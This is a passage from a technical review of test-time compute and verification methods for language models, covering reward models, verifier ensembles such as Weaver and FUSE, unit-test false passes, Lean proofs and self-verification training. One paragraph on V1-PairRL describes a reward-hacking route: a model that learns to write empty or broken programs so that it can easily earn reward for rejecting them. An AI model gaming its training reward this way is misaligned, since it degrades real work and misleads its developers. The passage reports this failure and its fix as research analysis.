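Checking each candidate more than once had helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500, so always using one check per candidate lost almost nothing on MATH-500 but 2.6 points on GPQA. Always using nine checks did worst on both benchmarks because it left too little compute for generating candidates at small budgets.

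The second row is Iyengar's adaptation of the scaling exponents that Singhi and colleagues derived for a model checking its own solutions. The result on GPQA therefore shows only that the exponents don't carry over to this panel of judges.

Some of the largest failures in his tests are less informative. On MATH with a simulated verifier, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points, mainly because one answer from Llama-3-70B needed more compute than the smallest budgets allowed, and the rule then submitted nothing. SPLIT instead sampled three answers from the 8B model and reached 36%. Anyone applying the rule by hand would have made a similar switch to a smaller model.

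### When a check makes a single attempt worse

The clearest example of a harmful check comes from SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue and no check, a 32-billion-parameter agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. When a language model estimated the probability that each fix was correct, and the system submitted only fixes with a probability of at least 0.5, the share resolved fell to 25.1%.

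With a single attempt, a filter can only withhold the answer, not find a better one, so the chance of success falls from p to τp, where p is the chance that the attempt is correct and τ is the true acceptance rate. The two percentages imply that the checker accepted about 77% of the correct fixes. Filtering would still make sense if a wrong fix did more harm than no fix, but Iyengar counts both as failures.

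Rejecting a correct fix matters less when there are more attempts, because another correct fix may follow. SPLIT selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more. Its average regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for no filter.

SPLIT did much worse, with a regret of 2.36 points, when it assumed the checker was equally accurate on every issue. The checker was actually more lenient on easy issues. Submitting the highest-rated fix required no threshold. It matched the best option with one attempt and beat every threshold with two or more.

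### How much a pilot has to get right

A pilot can lead to a good plan even when its forecasts are poor, because choosing a plan only requires ranking the options correctly. If the forecast accuracy is 50% for one plan and 45% for another, and the true figures are 40% and 36%, the first plan is still the better choice. On MATH with a simulated verifier, the largest error in Iyengar's forecasts averaged 11.1 points, but the regret (the shortfall from the best plan) was only 0.54.

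A pilot on half of MATH-500 requires generating 8,000 candidates, 32 for each of 250 problems, along with their verdicts. That compute is easier to justify for a system that will answer many thousands of questions than for one that will answer a few hundred. The pilot problems also came from the same benchmarks as the test problems, whereas a team's own questions may change over time.

The best rule also depends on the price of each model's tokens. On CodeContests, with real unit tests as the verifier, always using the strongest model was best when all models had the same price per token, but that rule lost about 0.9 points when larger models cost proportionally more. SPLIT's regret stayed between 0.45 and 0.62 points under all five pricing schemes, so a simple rule that suited the prices could beat it slightly.

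A team with many models to choose from can narrow the list before paying for checks. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, predicted how much best-of-64 would improve each of 56 combinations of model, training method and task. They used four statistics from the sampled answers:

- how much the share of the most common answer varies between problems
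- how spread out the answers to a typical problem are
- how much the answers vary in length
- how early the first correct answer appears

The predictor ranked the combinations well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is a perfect ranking), but fitting it required measured gains for some of them. A reward model did the selecting, so it is unclear whether the same statistics would predict gains from self-verification. An earlier version with 18 statistics ranked programming results worse than chance when its training data included no programming, so a pilot on mathematics is a poor guide to code.

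### Stopping at the first acceptance

A system can also use less compute on questions that turn out to be easy. If the verifier only accepts or rejects candidates, and the system would otherwise pick at random among the accepted ones, the system can stop at the first accepted candidate without losing accuracy.

In the earlier example with a precision ceiling of 69%, a system limited to 16 candidates would draw only about four on average and be just as accurate as if it had drawn all 16.

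Stopping early saves less compute on problems where no sample passes. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, it used 5% to 25% less compute for about the same accuracy, because the models never solved most of the problems. Letting the system use the saved compute on unsolved problems and choose which model to try next raised accuracy by 0.56 points on average. Most of that gain came from reallocating the compute rather than from switching between models.

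Using saved compute for extra attempts is riskier with self-verification, because answers accepted after many attempts are less reliable. The public tests in CodeContests rarely accept a wrong program, but with a more lenient checker, extra attempts could produce wrong answers to many questions that would otherwise have gone unanswered.

Stopping at the first accepted candidate also gives up the advantage of ranking. On the AIME problem where only one of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 200 candidates was correct, a system that took the first candidate to pass a single check would probably have submitted a wrong answer.

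### Adapting the number of candidates and checks

For systems that rank candidates by score, Wang and colleagues propose a method called OptScale, which estimates how many candidates each question needs. The user sets a target score and a confidence level α. If F is the share of candidates scoring below the target, the chance that all N candidates fall short is F^N. The system therefore needs

N ≥ log(1 − α) / log F

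Suppose the goal is a 90% chance that at least one candidate scores above 0.95. The system needs 11 candidates if 20% of the candidates for a question score that high, and 230 if only 1% do. OptScale draws about a third of the maximum number of candidates, fits a bell-shaped curve to their scores to estimate the score distribution F, and draws more only if the formula gives a larger number.

With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and a limit of 64 candidates, one version of OptScale scored 94.6% on MATH-500 using about 76,000 tokens per question. Ordinary best-of-64 scored 94.0% using 175,000. On AIME 2025, both scored 53.3%, and OptScale used only 4% fewer tokens, probably because few answers to such hard questions reach OptScale's target.

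A separate reward model provided these scores. With self-verification, stopping early could save more compute in absolute terms, since each candidate the system doesn't draw also doesn't need to be checked. However, OptScale stops when a high score is likely, whether or not the answer is correct. The stopping rule by Yano and colleagues instead aims to stop before high-scoring wrong answers displace correct ones.

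Voting can also adapt to the difficulty of a question. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method, adaptive self-consistency, which draws one answer at a time and stops once there is a clear majority. This uses less compute on easy questions, so checking should be measured against a more efficient alternative than the voting with a fixed number of answers that Singhi and colleagues used.

A system can also vary the number of checks per candidate. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) consider answers that must meet several criteria, such as correct arithmetic and valid logic. Each criterion has its own check, which requires its own amount of compute. An answer that fails one criterion is ruled out, so running a less compute-intensive check first can make a more intensive one unnecessary. Their algorithm estimates how much compute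 it would take to confirm each answer and concentrates on the answers that need the least.

The number of checks needed to confirm that an answer's average score is above a threshold grows with 1/(distance from the threshold)². With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that averages 0.6 needs about 16 times as many checks as one that averages 0.9. Checking borderline answers is therefore a poor use of compute if the goal is to confirm as many answers as possible. But when the goal is to pick the best answer to one question, it may be best to use the most compute on top candidates whose scores are close, which is why V1-Infer compares candidates with similar scores.

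Xue and colleagues prove a guarantee about the checker's average score, not the answer's correctness. A convincing wrong answer that averages 0.9 on every criterion would pass quickly and use little compute.

### When to vote, when to check and when to stop

These results suggest the following procedure for a team with some labelled problems:

1. If a program can compare the final answers, start with a majority vote. Increase the number of candidates until accuracy on the labelled problems levels off, which took about 128 for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH.
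2. Compare the vote's accuracy with coverage. If they are close, checking has little to add, and a stronger model is a better use of the remaining money. If coverage is much higher, the model is finding correct answers that the vote misses, and checking is worth testing.
3. Measure the real length of a check and calculate S(1 + λV). Use checks if they beat a vote of the same cost. If voting has already levelled off, decide whether the extra correct answers are worth the extra cost.
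4. If the answers can't be counted, as with proofs or software fixes, compare checking with a single attempt by a stronger model at the same price.
5. Start with a few checks per candidate. As the budget grows, add candidates faster than checks, unless the labelled problems show that more checks help more.
6. With only one attempt, submit it without a filter unless a wrong answer would be worse than no answer.
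7. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, stop at the first acceptance. If it ranks candidates, don't draw more than the pilot tested, because accuracy can fall as the pool grows.
8. Set a limit for each question in advance. If nothing has passed by then, give no answer or hand the question to a person.

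## Replacing self-checks with learned or executable verifiers

A learned or executable verifier can judge candidates in place of the generator. A learned verifier can score them without writing out a check, and an executable verifier can run them or test them against fixed rules. Both make errors, and an executable verifier works only on answers that a machine can test, so the best choice depends on the task as well as the compute required.

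### Outcome and step-level reward models

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer so that it outputs a number instead of the next token. An outcome reward model gives one number for a finished solution. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained on GSM8K was an early example. Its training labels are easy to produce because a program can compare final answers, but a solution that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same label as a sound one.

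A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution. Its training data needs a label for every step. People can write these labels, or a program can estimate them by having a model continue many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. The system then combines the step scores. Averaging them can hide a bad step: if four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.73, while the minimum is 0.2. Multiplying the scores also exposes a bad step but penalises long solutions, since 20 good steps that score 0.97 each give only 0.54.

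A reward model reads the candidate once and writes nothing. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so an 8-billion-parameter reward model adds roughly 11% to the compute that a 70-billion-parameter generator uses to write its candidates. Having the generator write a check twice as long as each candidate would instead add 200%.

Choosing a good reward model is harder, because a high rank on a general benchmark is a poor substitute for testing on the task itself. Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and let the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench choose among them. Its picks scored 78.2% on MATH-500, compared with 78.0% for submitting the first candidate and 83.0% for a majority vote. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used labels to find the most accurate verifier in the same collection, which scored 87.2%.

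Most reward models also score each candidate separately, so their scores don't reflect whether other candidates gave the same answer. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier that processes all the candidates together. It uses the generator's internal activations for each final answer and the share of candidates that gave the same answer to estimate each candidate's chance of being correct. With 16 candidates this takes about 0.006 seconds, while a method that prompts a language model to pick the best solution takes about 130 seconds.

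The verifier raised accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 6% over strong baselines with 64 candidates. Another version scores provisional answers while the generator is still writing and stops all the candidates once one answer scores high enough. It matched the baselines' accuracy in less than half the time. Kim and colleagues tested the method on a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The method needs the generator's activations, which companies selling access to closed models generally don't provide.

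### How Weaver weights its verifiers

If no single verifier is reliable, a system can combine several. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) prompts ordinary language models to check different aspects of an answer, which requires no training. The paper reports that this method scales better than majority voting and improves results even when the same model writes and checks the answers.

Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines up to 33 open reward models and prompted judges. The success rates of these verifiers differ by as much as 37.5 percentage points, so a plain average gives poor verifiers too much influence. Training the weights on labelled answers to all the questions beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but nobody has those labels in practice. When only 1% of the questions had labels, the accuracy of the trained weights fell by 20.1% on average.

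Weaver gets around this by using the labels for only one quantity:

1. It converts every score to an acceptance or a rejection and discards verifiers that seem uninformative.
2. It estimates p, the share of candidates that are correct, from the labelled 1%, which may be only five to ten questions.
3. It estimates each verifier's true acceptance rate τ and false acceptance rate f from how often the verifiers agree on unlabelled candidates.
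4. It combines the verdicts into a probability that each candidate is correct and submits the candidate with the highest probability.

The third step assumes that, among correct candidates and among wrong ones, the verifiers' verdicts are independent. For any two verifiers i and j,

P(both accept) = pτᵢτⱼ + (1 − p)fᵢfⱼ

The system doesn't need to know any correct answers to count how often both verifiers in a pair accept. With enough pairs, it can find the values of τ and f that best fit all the counts.

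A simple case shows why agreement reveals accuracy. Suppose that each verifier is right equally often on correct and wrong candidates. If two verifiers have accuracies a and b and agree on a share g of the candidates, then

2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose that A and B agree 62% of the time, A and C 53%, and B and C 52%. The left-hand sides are 0.24, 0.06 and 0.04. For A, this gives (2a − 1)² = 0.24 × 0.06 / 0.04 = 0.36, so A is right 80% of the time, assuming it does better than chance. The same calculation gives 70% for B and 55% for C.

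These accuracies determine the weights. A's acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and rejections by B and C multiply them by 0.3/0.7 and 0.45/0.55. The overall factor is 1.4, so A's acceptance outweighs both rejections, whereas a majority vote would reject the candidate.

The method fails if verifiers make the same mistakes, as language-model judges often do. If B and C shared errors, they would agree more often, and the formula would overrate both and underrate A.

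### Weaver's results and cost

The table shows the accuracy of each way of choosing among 100 candidates from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The two MMLU benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| How the system chose | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
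| Self-verification | 78.1% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| Multi-agent verification | 81.3% | 47.8% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| Perfect selection (coverage) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

Self-verification did no better than submitting the first candidate, but this doesn't show that the model can't check its own work. Singhi and colleagues found a small gain over voting on MATH when the same Llama model checked its own solutions many times, though this took 64 times as much compute. The comparison also favours Weaver because its reward models had already been trained on large sets of labelled answers, which aren't included in the 1% of labels that Weaver itself needs.

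Weaver also worked with smaller models. With candidates from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and verifiers no larger than 8 billion parameters, it averaged 70.0% across the four benchmarks, close to the 71.6% for a majority vote among candidates from the 70B model. Adding verifiers helped more than collecting several scores from each one, but the gains shrank as new verifiers repeated the errors of earlier ones.

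Iyengar tested Weaver's published scores by selecting the highest-scoring candidate as the answer. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 86% to 93% as the number of candidates grew from 4 to 64, compared with about 81% when language-model judges made the selection. On GPQA, accuracy was about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per candidate.

That 43% is hard to reconcile with the 72.1% in the table. Lee and colleagues report a third figure, 66.4%, for a set of GPQA questions with the same single-attempt accuracy and coverage as the set in the table. The studies used different question sets and different numbers of labels, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a spread of almost 30 points. Until someone explains it, Weaver's results are much less certain on science questions than on mathematics, and a team should test the combined score on its own labelled problems.

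Running all the verifiers also takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 35.35 exaFLOPs for 100 candidates, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. They then trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score, which reduced the total to 1.01 exaFLOPs. They describe this as a 99.97% saving, but the reduction is only 97%. The figures are consistent if both totals include generating the candidates, because the small model adds only 0.57% to the compute for generation. On this reading, the full set of verifiers uses about 34 times as much compute as the generator.

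The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained it on 80% of a benchmark's data and tested it on the rest, so it might do worse on questions unlike the benchmark's.

### Combining verifiers without any labels

Lee and colleagues' method, FUSE, also infers verifiers' accuracy from their agreement, but it estimates the share of correct candidates without labels. It does this by comparing how verifiers vary together in pairs and in groups of three.

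FUSE takes its mathematics from earlier work on combining classifiers, which assumes that their errors are independent. The earlier method did worse than a plain average in seven of ten settings when applied directly to language-model verifiers. FUSE therefore adjusts the score at which each verifier counts as accepting a candidate, to try to make the verdicts behave more like independent ones.

FUSE can test without labels whether the verifiers' verdicts are independent given correctness. For verifiers 1, 2 and 3, let T₁₂₃ be their joint covariance, which measures how all three vary together, and let Σ₁₂ be the covariance of the first two. If the verdicts are independent in this sense, T₁₂₃/Σ₁₂ depends only on verifier 3, so it should stay the same when any other pair replaces verifiers 1 and 2. FUSE chooses the thresholds that make such ratios vary least. It then estimates each candidate's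 chance of being correct from every group of three verifiers, averages the estimates, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to the averages.

The table compares FUSE with Weaver and a plain average. Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions in these tests. The two Llama models generated 100 candidates per question and the other models 50.

| Generator and benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE |
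|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, MATH-500 | 78.0% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Llama 70B, GPQA | 42.9% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 49.9% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Llama 8B, GPQA | 28.3% | 30.5% | 37.8% | 47.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, olympiad questions | 53.3% | 57.7% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | not reported | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |

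With the 70B model on MATH-500, a plain average of the verifiers is 10 points better than a majority vote, and Weaver's weighting adds one more point, so most of the benefit comes from having many verifiers. Weighting matters more on GPQA, where the verifiers presumably differ more in quality. On the olympiad questions, the nine verifiers were about equally good, so there was little to gain from weighting them.

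The results on Humanity's Last Exam are discouraging, and they are the most relevant to current models. Lee and colleagues removed every question for which none of the 50 candidates was correct, so a perfect selector would have scored 100%. FUSE combined seven verifiers, including leading commercial models, and gained 2.2 points over a single attempt, or about 14 of the 649 questions. Three of the other ways of combining the verifiers, including Weaver and a plain average, did slightly worse than picking a candidate at random.

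FUSE also has to assume that more than half of the verifiers are better than chance. If most of them rated a common wrong answer above the correct one, FUSE would treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### When only part of an answer can be checked

Even when an answer has no reliable overall score, a verifier can check its individual claims. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) considers questions about medical images, where a candidate answer might identify the type of scan correctly but describe an abnormality that isn't there.

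Their system lists the claims in all the candidates and records which candidates assert or deny each one. Checking one claim can therefore raise some candidates' scores and lower others'. The system starts from a majority vote and uses a limited budget on the checks most likely to change the winner. A claim on which all the leading candidates agree isn't worth checking, since the result would move their scores together.

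In an ideal case, 64 candidates would cover every possible combination of six yes-or-no claims. Checking each claim once would then identify the correct candidate in six checks, whereas checking whole candidates one at a time would take 61 checks to find it with at least 95% probability. Real candidates overlap much more, so the saving would be smaller.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of medical questions, with 16 candidate answers per question and a larger model as the checker. It corrected some of the majority vote's mistakes but did not help everywhere. It can't help if no candidate is correct, which was the case for 18% to 39% of the questions, depending on the set. It also depends on each check being reliable, and a language model reading a medical image can misjudge a single claim as well as a whole answer.

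### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Unit tests don't depend on a model's opinion, but they check only the inputs their writers included. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how many wrong programs pass such tests. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues then ran the programs that passed through the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and treated those results as the truth.

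One task is to return only the positive numbers in a list. One incorrect program selects the right numbers but converts them to whole numbers, so 2.5 becomes 2. It passes the original tests because they contain only whole numbers. Other incorrect programs that passed the original tests failed on an empty list, dropped duplicates, or were too slow for large inputs.

Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were wrong fell almost linearly as the model's single-attempt accuracy rose. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the difference between weaker and stronger models. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

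This limits sampling, because more attempts can't raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct (the precision ceiling). For several weaker models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so they could not match it even with unlimited attempts.

A benchmark that uses the same tests to select programs and to grade them misses any errors the tests don't cover. Brown and colleagues found that 250 attempts fixed 56% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, but they counted every fix that passed the project's tests, so some of those fixes may contain such errors.

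For every model tested, false passes also followed style instructions about variable names, comments and line length less often than correct programs did. A human reviewer might therefore notice something wrong with some of them, but Stroebl and colleagues did not test this.

### Why a few attempts can be best

A wrong program can do more harm than no program, for instance by introducing a security flaw. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct submission a value of 1, each wrong submission a cost c, and no submission a value of 0. The expected value is

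P(correct program submitted) − c × P(wrong program submitted)

They assumed that extra attempts are free, so any limit on the best number of attempts comes from wrong submissions alone.

As with any imperfect verifier, a program that passes after many failures is less trustworthy than one that passes early. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of the tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The system stops at the first program that passes. These assumptions give the following results:

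| Attempt | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Worth making if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.62 |

The last column is the ratio of the two before it. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good (c = 1), the system should stop after two attempts. At c = 2, one attempt is best, and at c = 10, the system shouldn't use the model at all. If c is below about 0.6, every further attempt is worthwhile.

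The measured results were similar. At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main test. At low values of c, Code Llama and Cohere's Command models could make many more attempts, because their share of false passes rose more slowly. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference. They don't claim that any particular value of c is realistic, so a team has to decide how bad a wrong program would be before using the result.

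### Stronger models and fixed tests

Iyengar repeated part of this analysis in 2026 with 17 models on HumanEval+. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The models' ranking by this rate nearly matched their ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97. He found the same pattern on MBPP+ and in the public tests of CodeContests.

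This is compatible with the finding that weaker models produce more false passes, because the two rates have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed. A stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs, but those are harder to catch, presumably because they fail only on unusual inputs.

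Suppose the weak model solves 10% of the tasks and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program. With false acceptance rates of 1.5% and 31%, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. A passing program from the strong model is still more likely to be correct, even though the tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

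Reward models show a similar effect. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 that Iyengar tested passed the larger Llama model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. The effect disappeared when he set a separate pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only nine of the 19 then passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. Reward models tend to score all of the stronger model's answers higher, whether right or wrong, and a higher pass mark for that model cancels this out.

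A test suite has no acceptance threshold to tune. A program must pass every test, so the only way to make the standard stricter is to write new tests. Re-tuning a reward model's threshold for a new generator requires labelled answers from that generator. Re-tuning is unnecessary if the system just submits the highest-scoring candidate from one generator, because only the order of the scores matters in that case.

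### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, so its verdict doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. If it accepts a proof that adds no assumptions of its own, the formal statement is a theorem. Because the false acceptance rate is effectively zero, the system can keep sampling proofs without a growing risk of submitting a wrong one, and accuracy rises with coverage.

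The checker can still reject a valid proof, for instance if it runs out of time. Stroebl and colleagues point out that this usually matters little because the system can draw another candidate. The main practical limit is that the model has to write its proof in a formal language, and not all mathematics is easy to express in one.

The checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches the intended question. Suppose the question is whether two positive cubes can add up to another cube. The answer is no, but if the formal version leaves out "positive", Lean will accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as proof that the answer is yes. Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they can't be negative.

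Repeated sampling makes a faulty formal statement more dangerous, because if a mistranslation has made a hard problem easy, thousands of attempts are likely to find the easy proof. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, which is usually far less work than checking a long proof. The ten solutions with Lean certificates that OpenAI published in August 2026 also need this check. If the model judges its own translation, the check is ordinary self-verification, with all its weaknesses.

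### Tests that the model writes itself

Most programming requests come without a test suite, so a system may have the model write tests from the request, each with an input and an expected output. It then runs every candidate program on those inputs. This reliably shows what each program outputs, but the expected outputs are still the model's judgement.

If the model misunderstood the request when writing the program, it may repeat the misunderstanding in the tests. In the task about positive numbers, a model that didn't think of decimals while programming might also leave them out of its tests, and the wrong program would pass.

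Self-written tests can also reject correct programs. Suppose the model writes ten tests and gets each expected output right 90% of the time, independently. All ten will be right only about 35% of the time. Otherwise, at least one test is wrong, and a system that requires programs to pass every test will reject all the correct ones. It might also accept an incorrect program that makes the same mistake as the faulty test. Drawing more candidates doesn't help, because all of them are run against the same tests.

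Ranking programs by how many tests they pass is more forgiving than requiring them to pass every test. The system can also look for agreement between programs and tests, as CodeT (2022) does. Alternatively, the model can write only test inputs, and the system can run the candidates on them to see where their outputs differ. The model then has to decide only which output is right for that input, which should be easier than judging a whole program.

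Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left model-written tests as an open question. They expect model-written tests to vary in quality and to reject some correct programs, which could put weaker models at an even greater disadvantage. A pilot of a system that relies on model-written tests should therefore run those tests on known correct programs as well as wrong ones.

The table compares the three kinds of verifier. Self-written tests fall between the first and the last.

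| | Self-verification | Learned verifier | Executable verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can judge | Any answer the model can read | Answers similar to its training data | Programs, formal proofs and other answers a machine can test |
| Main source of error | Misconceptions that affect both solving and checking | Gaps in training data, and errors that several verifiers share | Missing tests, or a formal statement that differs from the question |
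| Cost | Often more than writing the candidate, especially with repeated checks | One reading per candidate for a reward model, but about 34 times the cost of generation for all of Weaver's verifiers | Usually little computation, but someone must write the tests or the formal statement |
| Effect of more candidates | Accuracy levels off, and can fall if convincing mistakes appear | Accuracy levels off or falls with many single reward models, and combinations can keep improving for longer | With tests, accuracy levels off and wrong submissions increase. With a proof checker, accuracy rises with coverage |

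## Training a model to check its own answers

To avoid training and running a second model as a verifier, a developer can train the generator to judge its own answers, usually through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards only correct solutions, while joint training also rewards the model for correctly judging its own solutions.

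Joint training can help a model choose better among its candidate answers. It can also help the model write better candidates, so that even a single attempt is right more often. Either improvement can raise the best-of-16 score, so a higher score doesn't show which one occurred.

### V1-PairRL: solving and judging in one step

Singh and colleagues, whose V1-Infer chooses among candidates by comparing pairs, also train a model for this job. In each step of their training method, V1-PairRL:

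1. The model writes four programs for a problem, and the problem's tests show which are correct.
2. Each program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
3. The system groups the same programs into pairs, and the model rates both programs in each pair.
4. The model earns a second reward for ratings that agree with the tests. The two rewards count equally.

Let v be a rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. A rating scores 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise. For a correct program, a rating of 0.9 therefore scores 0.9, while a rating of 0.7 scores 0. The reward for a pair is the average of its two scores.

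The 0.2 limit stops the model from rating everything 0.5. Without the limit, a rating of 0.5 always earns 0.5. A model that can't tell whether a program is correct would earn the same on average by guessing 0 or 1, and a model that is 60% sure the program is correct would earn only 0.6 on average by rating it 1. With the limit, the rating of 1 still earns 0.6 on average, but a rating of 0.5 earns nothing.

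A drawback of this reward is that it doesn't teach the model to express confidence accurately. A model that is 60% sure does best by giving the same extreme rating as one that is certain, yet V1-Infer treats a wide margin between two ratings as a sign of confidence.

The other failure occurs when both programs in a pair are wrong. The model could earn the full judging reward by rating both 0, and empty or obviously broken programs are the easiest to reject. Since the same model writes and judges, training can push it towards writing such programs. Singh and colleagues prevent this by using only pairs with at least one correct program. But the model is then never trained to judge two wrong programs together, so its ratings may not reliably indicate whether any candidate is correct. This matters less for choosing the best candidate, which only requires ranking the candidates correctly.

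Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems. They compared V1-PairRL with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a version of joint training in which the model rates each program separately. The table shows V1-PairRL's lead in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Lead over training on separate ratings, choosing among 16 | Lead over ordinary training, one attempt |
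|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench-v5 (279 problems) | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 (131) | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| CodeContests (165) | 7.3 | 8.7 |

On LiveCodeBench-v5, the V1-PairRL model scored 53.9% and the other model 47.4%, a lead of 6.5 points. Training may not explain the whole lead, because the two models also selected their answers differently. The V1-PairRL model made 32 pairwise comparisons, while the other rated each of the 16 candidates once, and comparing pairs also helps models without this training.

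A cleaner test used V1-Infer with 32 comparisons for both V1-PairRL and ordinary training. V1-PairRL still led by 3.6 points on one version of LiveCodeBench. Its single attempts were already almost three points better, so most of this lead probably comes from writing better programs. Similarly, on CodeContests, V1-PairRL led training on separate ratings by about six points with one attempt and by 7.3 after selection. The evidence that V1-PairRL improves the first answer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves selection.

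Longer reasoning may explain some of the improvement in first answers. All the trained models wrote longer reasoning and often reached the token limit, especially the one with ordinary training. Singh and colleagues gave unfinished answers another 2,000 tokens, but having to finish within that limit may make an answer worse.

The model also needs to train on its current mistakes. When Singh and colleagues instead used programs the model had written before training began, the results were worse on all three benchmarks.

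### Training on verdicts alone

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the reward for solving problems. The model writes eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program checks them against the known answers. The system drops problems with no correct solution and picks equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from a variety of problems. The model then judges these solutions and earns a reward only when its verdict is right.

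The table compares this with ordinary training on the same problems. "Solving" is the average accuracy of a single attempt over six mathematics benchmarks, and the number in brackets is the average solution length in tokens. "Judging" is the model's accuracy in judging solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving: ordinary training | Solving: verdicts only | Judging: untrained | Judging: ordinary training | Judging: verdicts only |
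|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% (1,604) | 21.7% (1,227) | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% (3,273) | 29.5% (1,936) | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% (4,458) | 38.4% (1,152) | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and their solutions were much shorter. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models detect their mistakes while solving and write fewer unnecessary checks. In a test of this idea, GPT-4.1 inserted errors into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems. The models trained to judge recovered from these errors more often than untrained models or those with ordinary training.

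For the smallest model, though, ordinary training was a weak baseline. It raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 by only two points, from 52.2% to 54.2%. The advantage in judging also almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues tested no larger models.

They tested selection only with the 1.5B model, combining a majority vote among its candidate answers with its own verdicts on them. Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy of the vote alone, then of the vote with self-verification.

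| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2%, 52.4% | 22.4%, 22.3% | 14.3%, 10.7% | 3.3%, 3.3% |
| Ordinary | 54.2%, 53.0% | 23.4%, 23.6% | 15.8%, 13.6% | 0%, 0% |
| Verdicts only | 55.2%, 56.4% | 25.8%, 27.2% | 16.2%, 16.2% | 3.3%, 6.7% |

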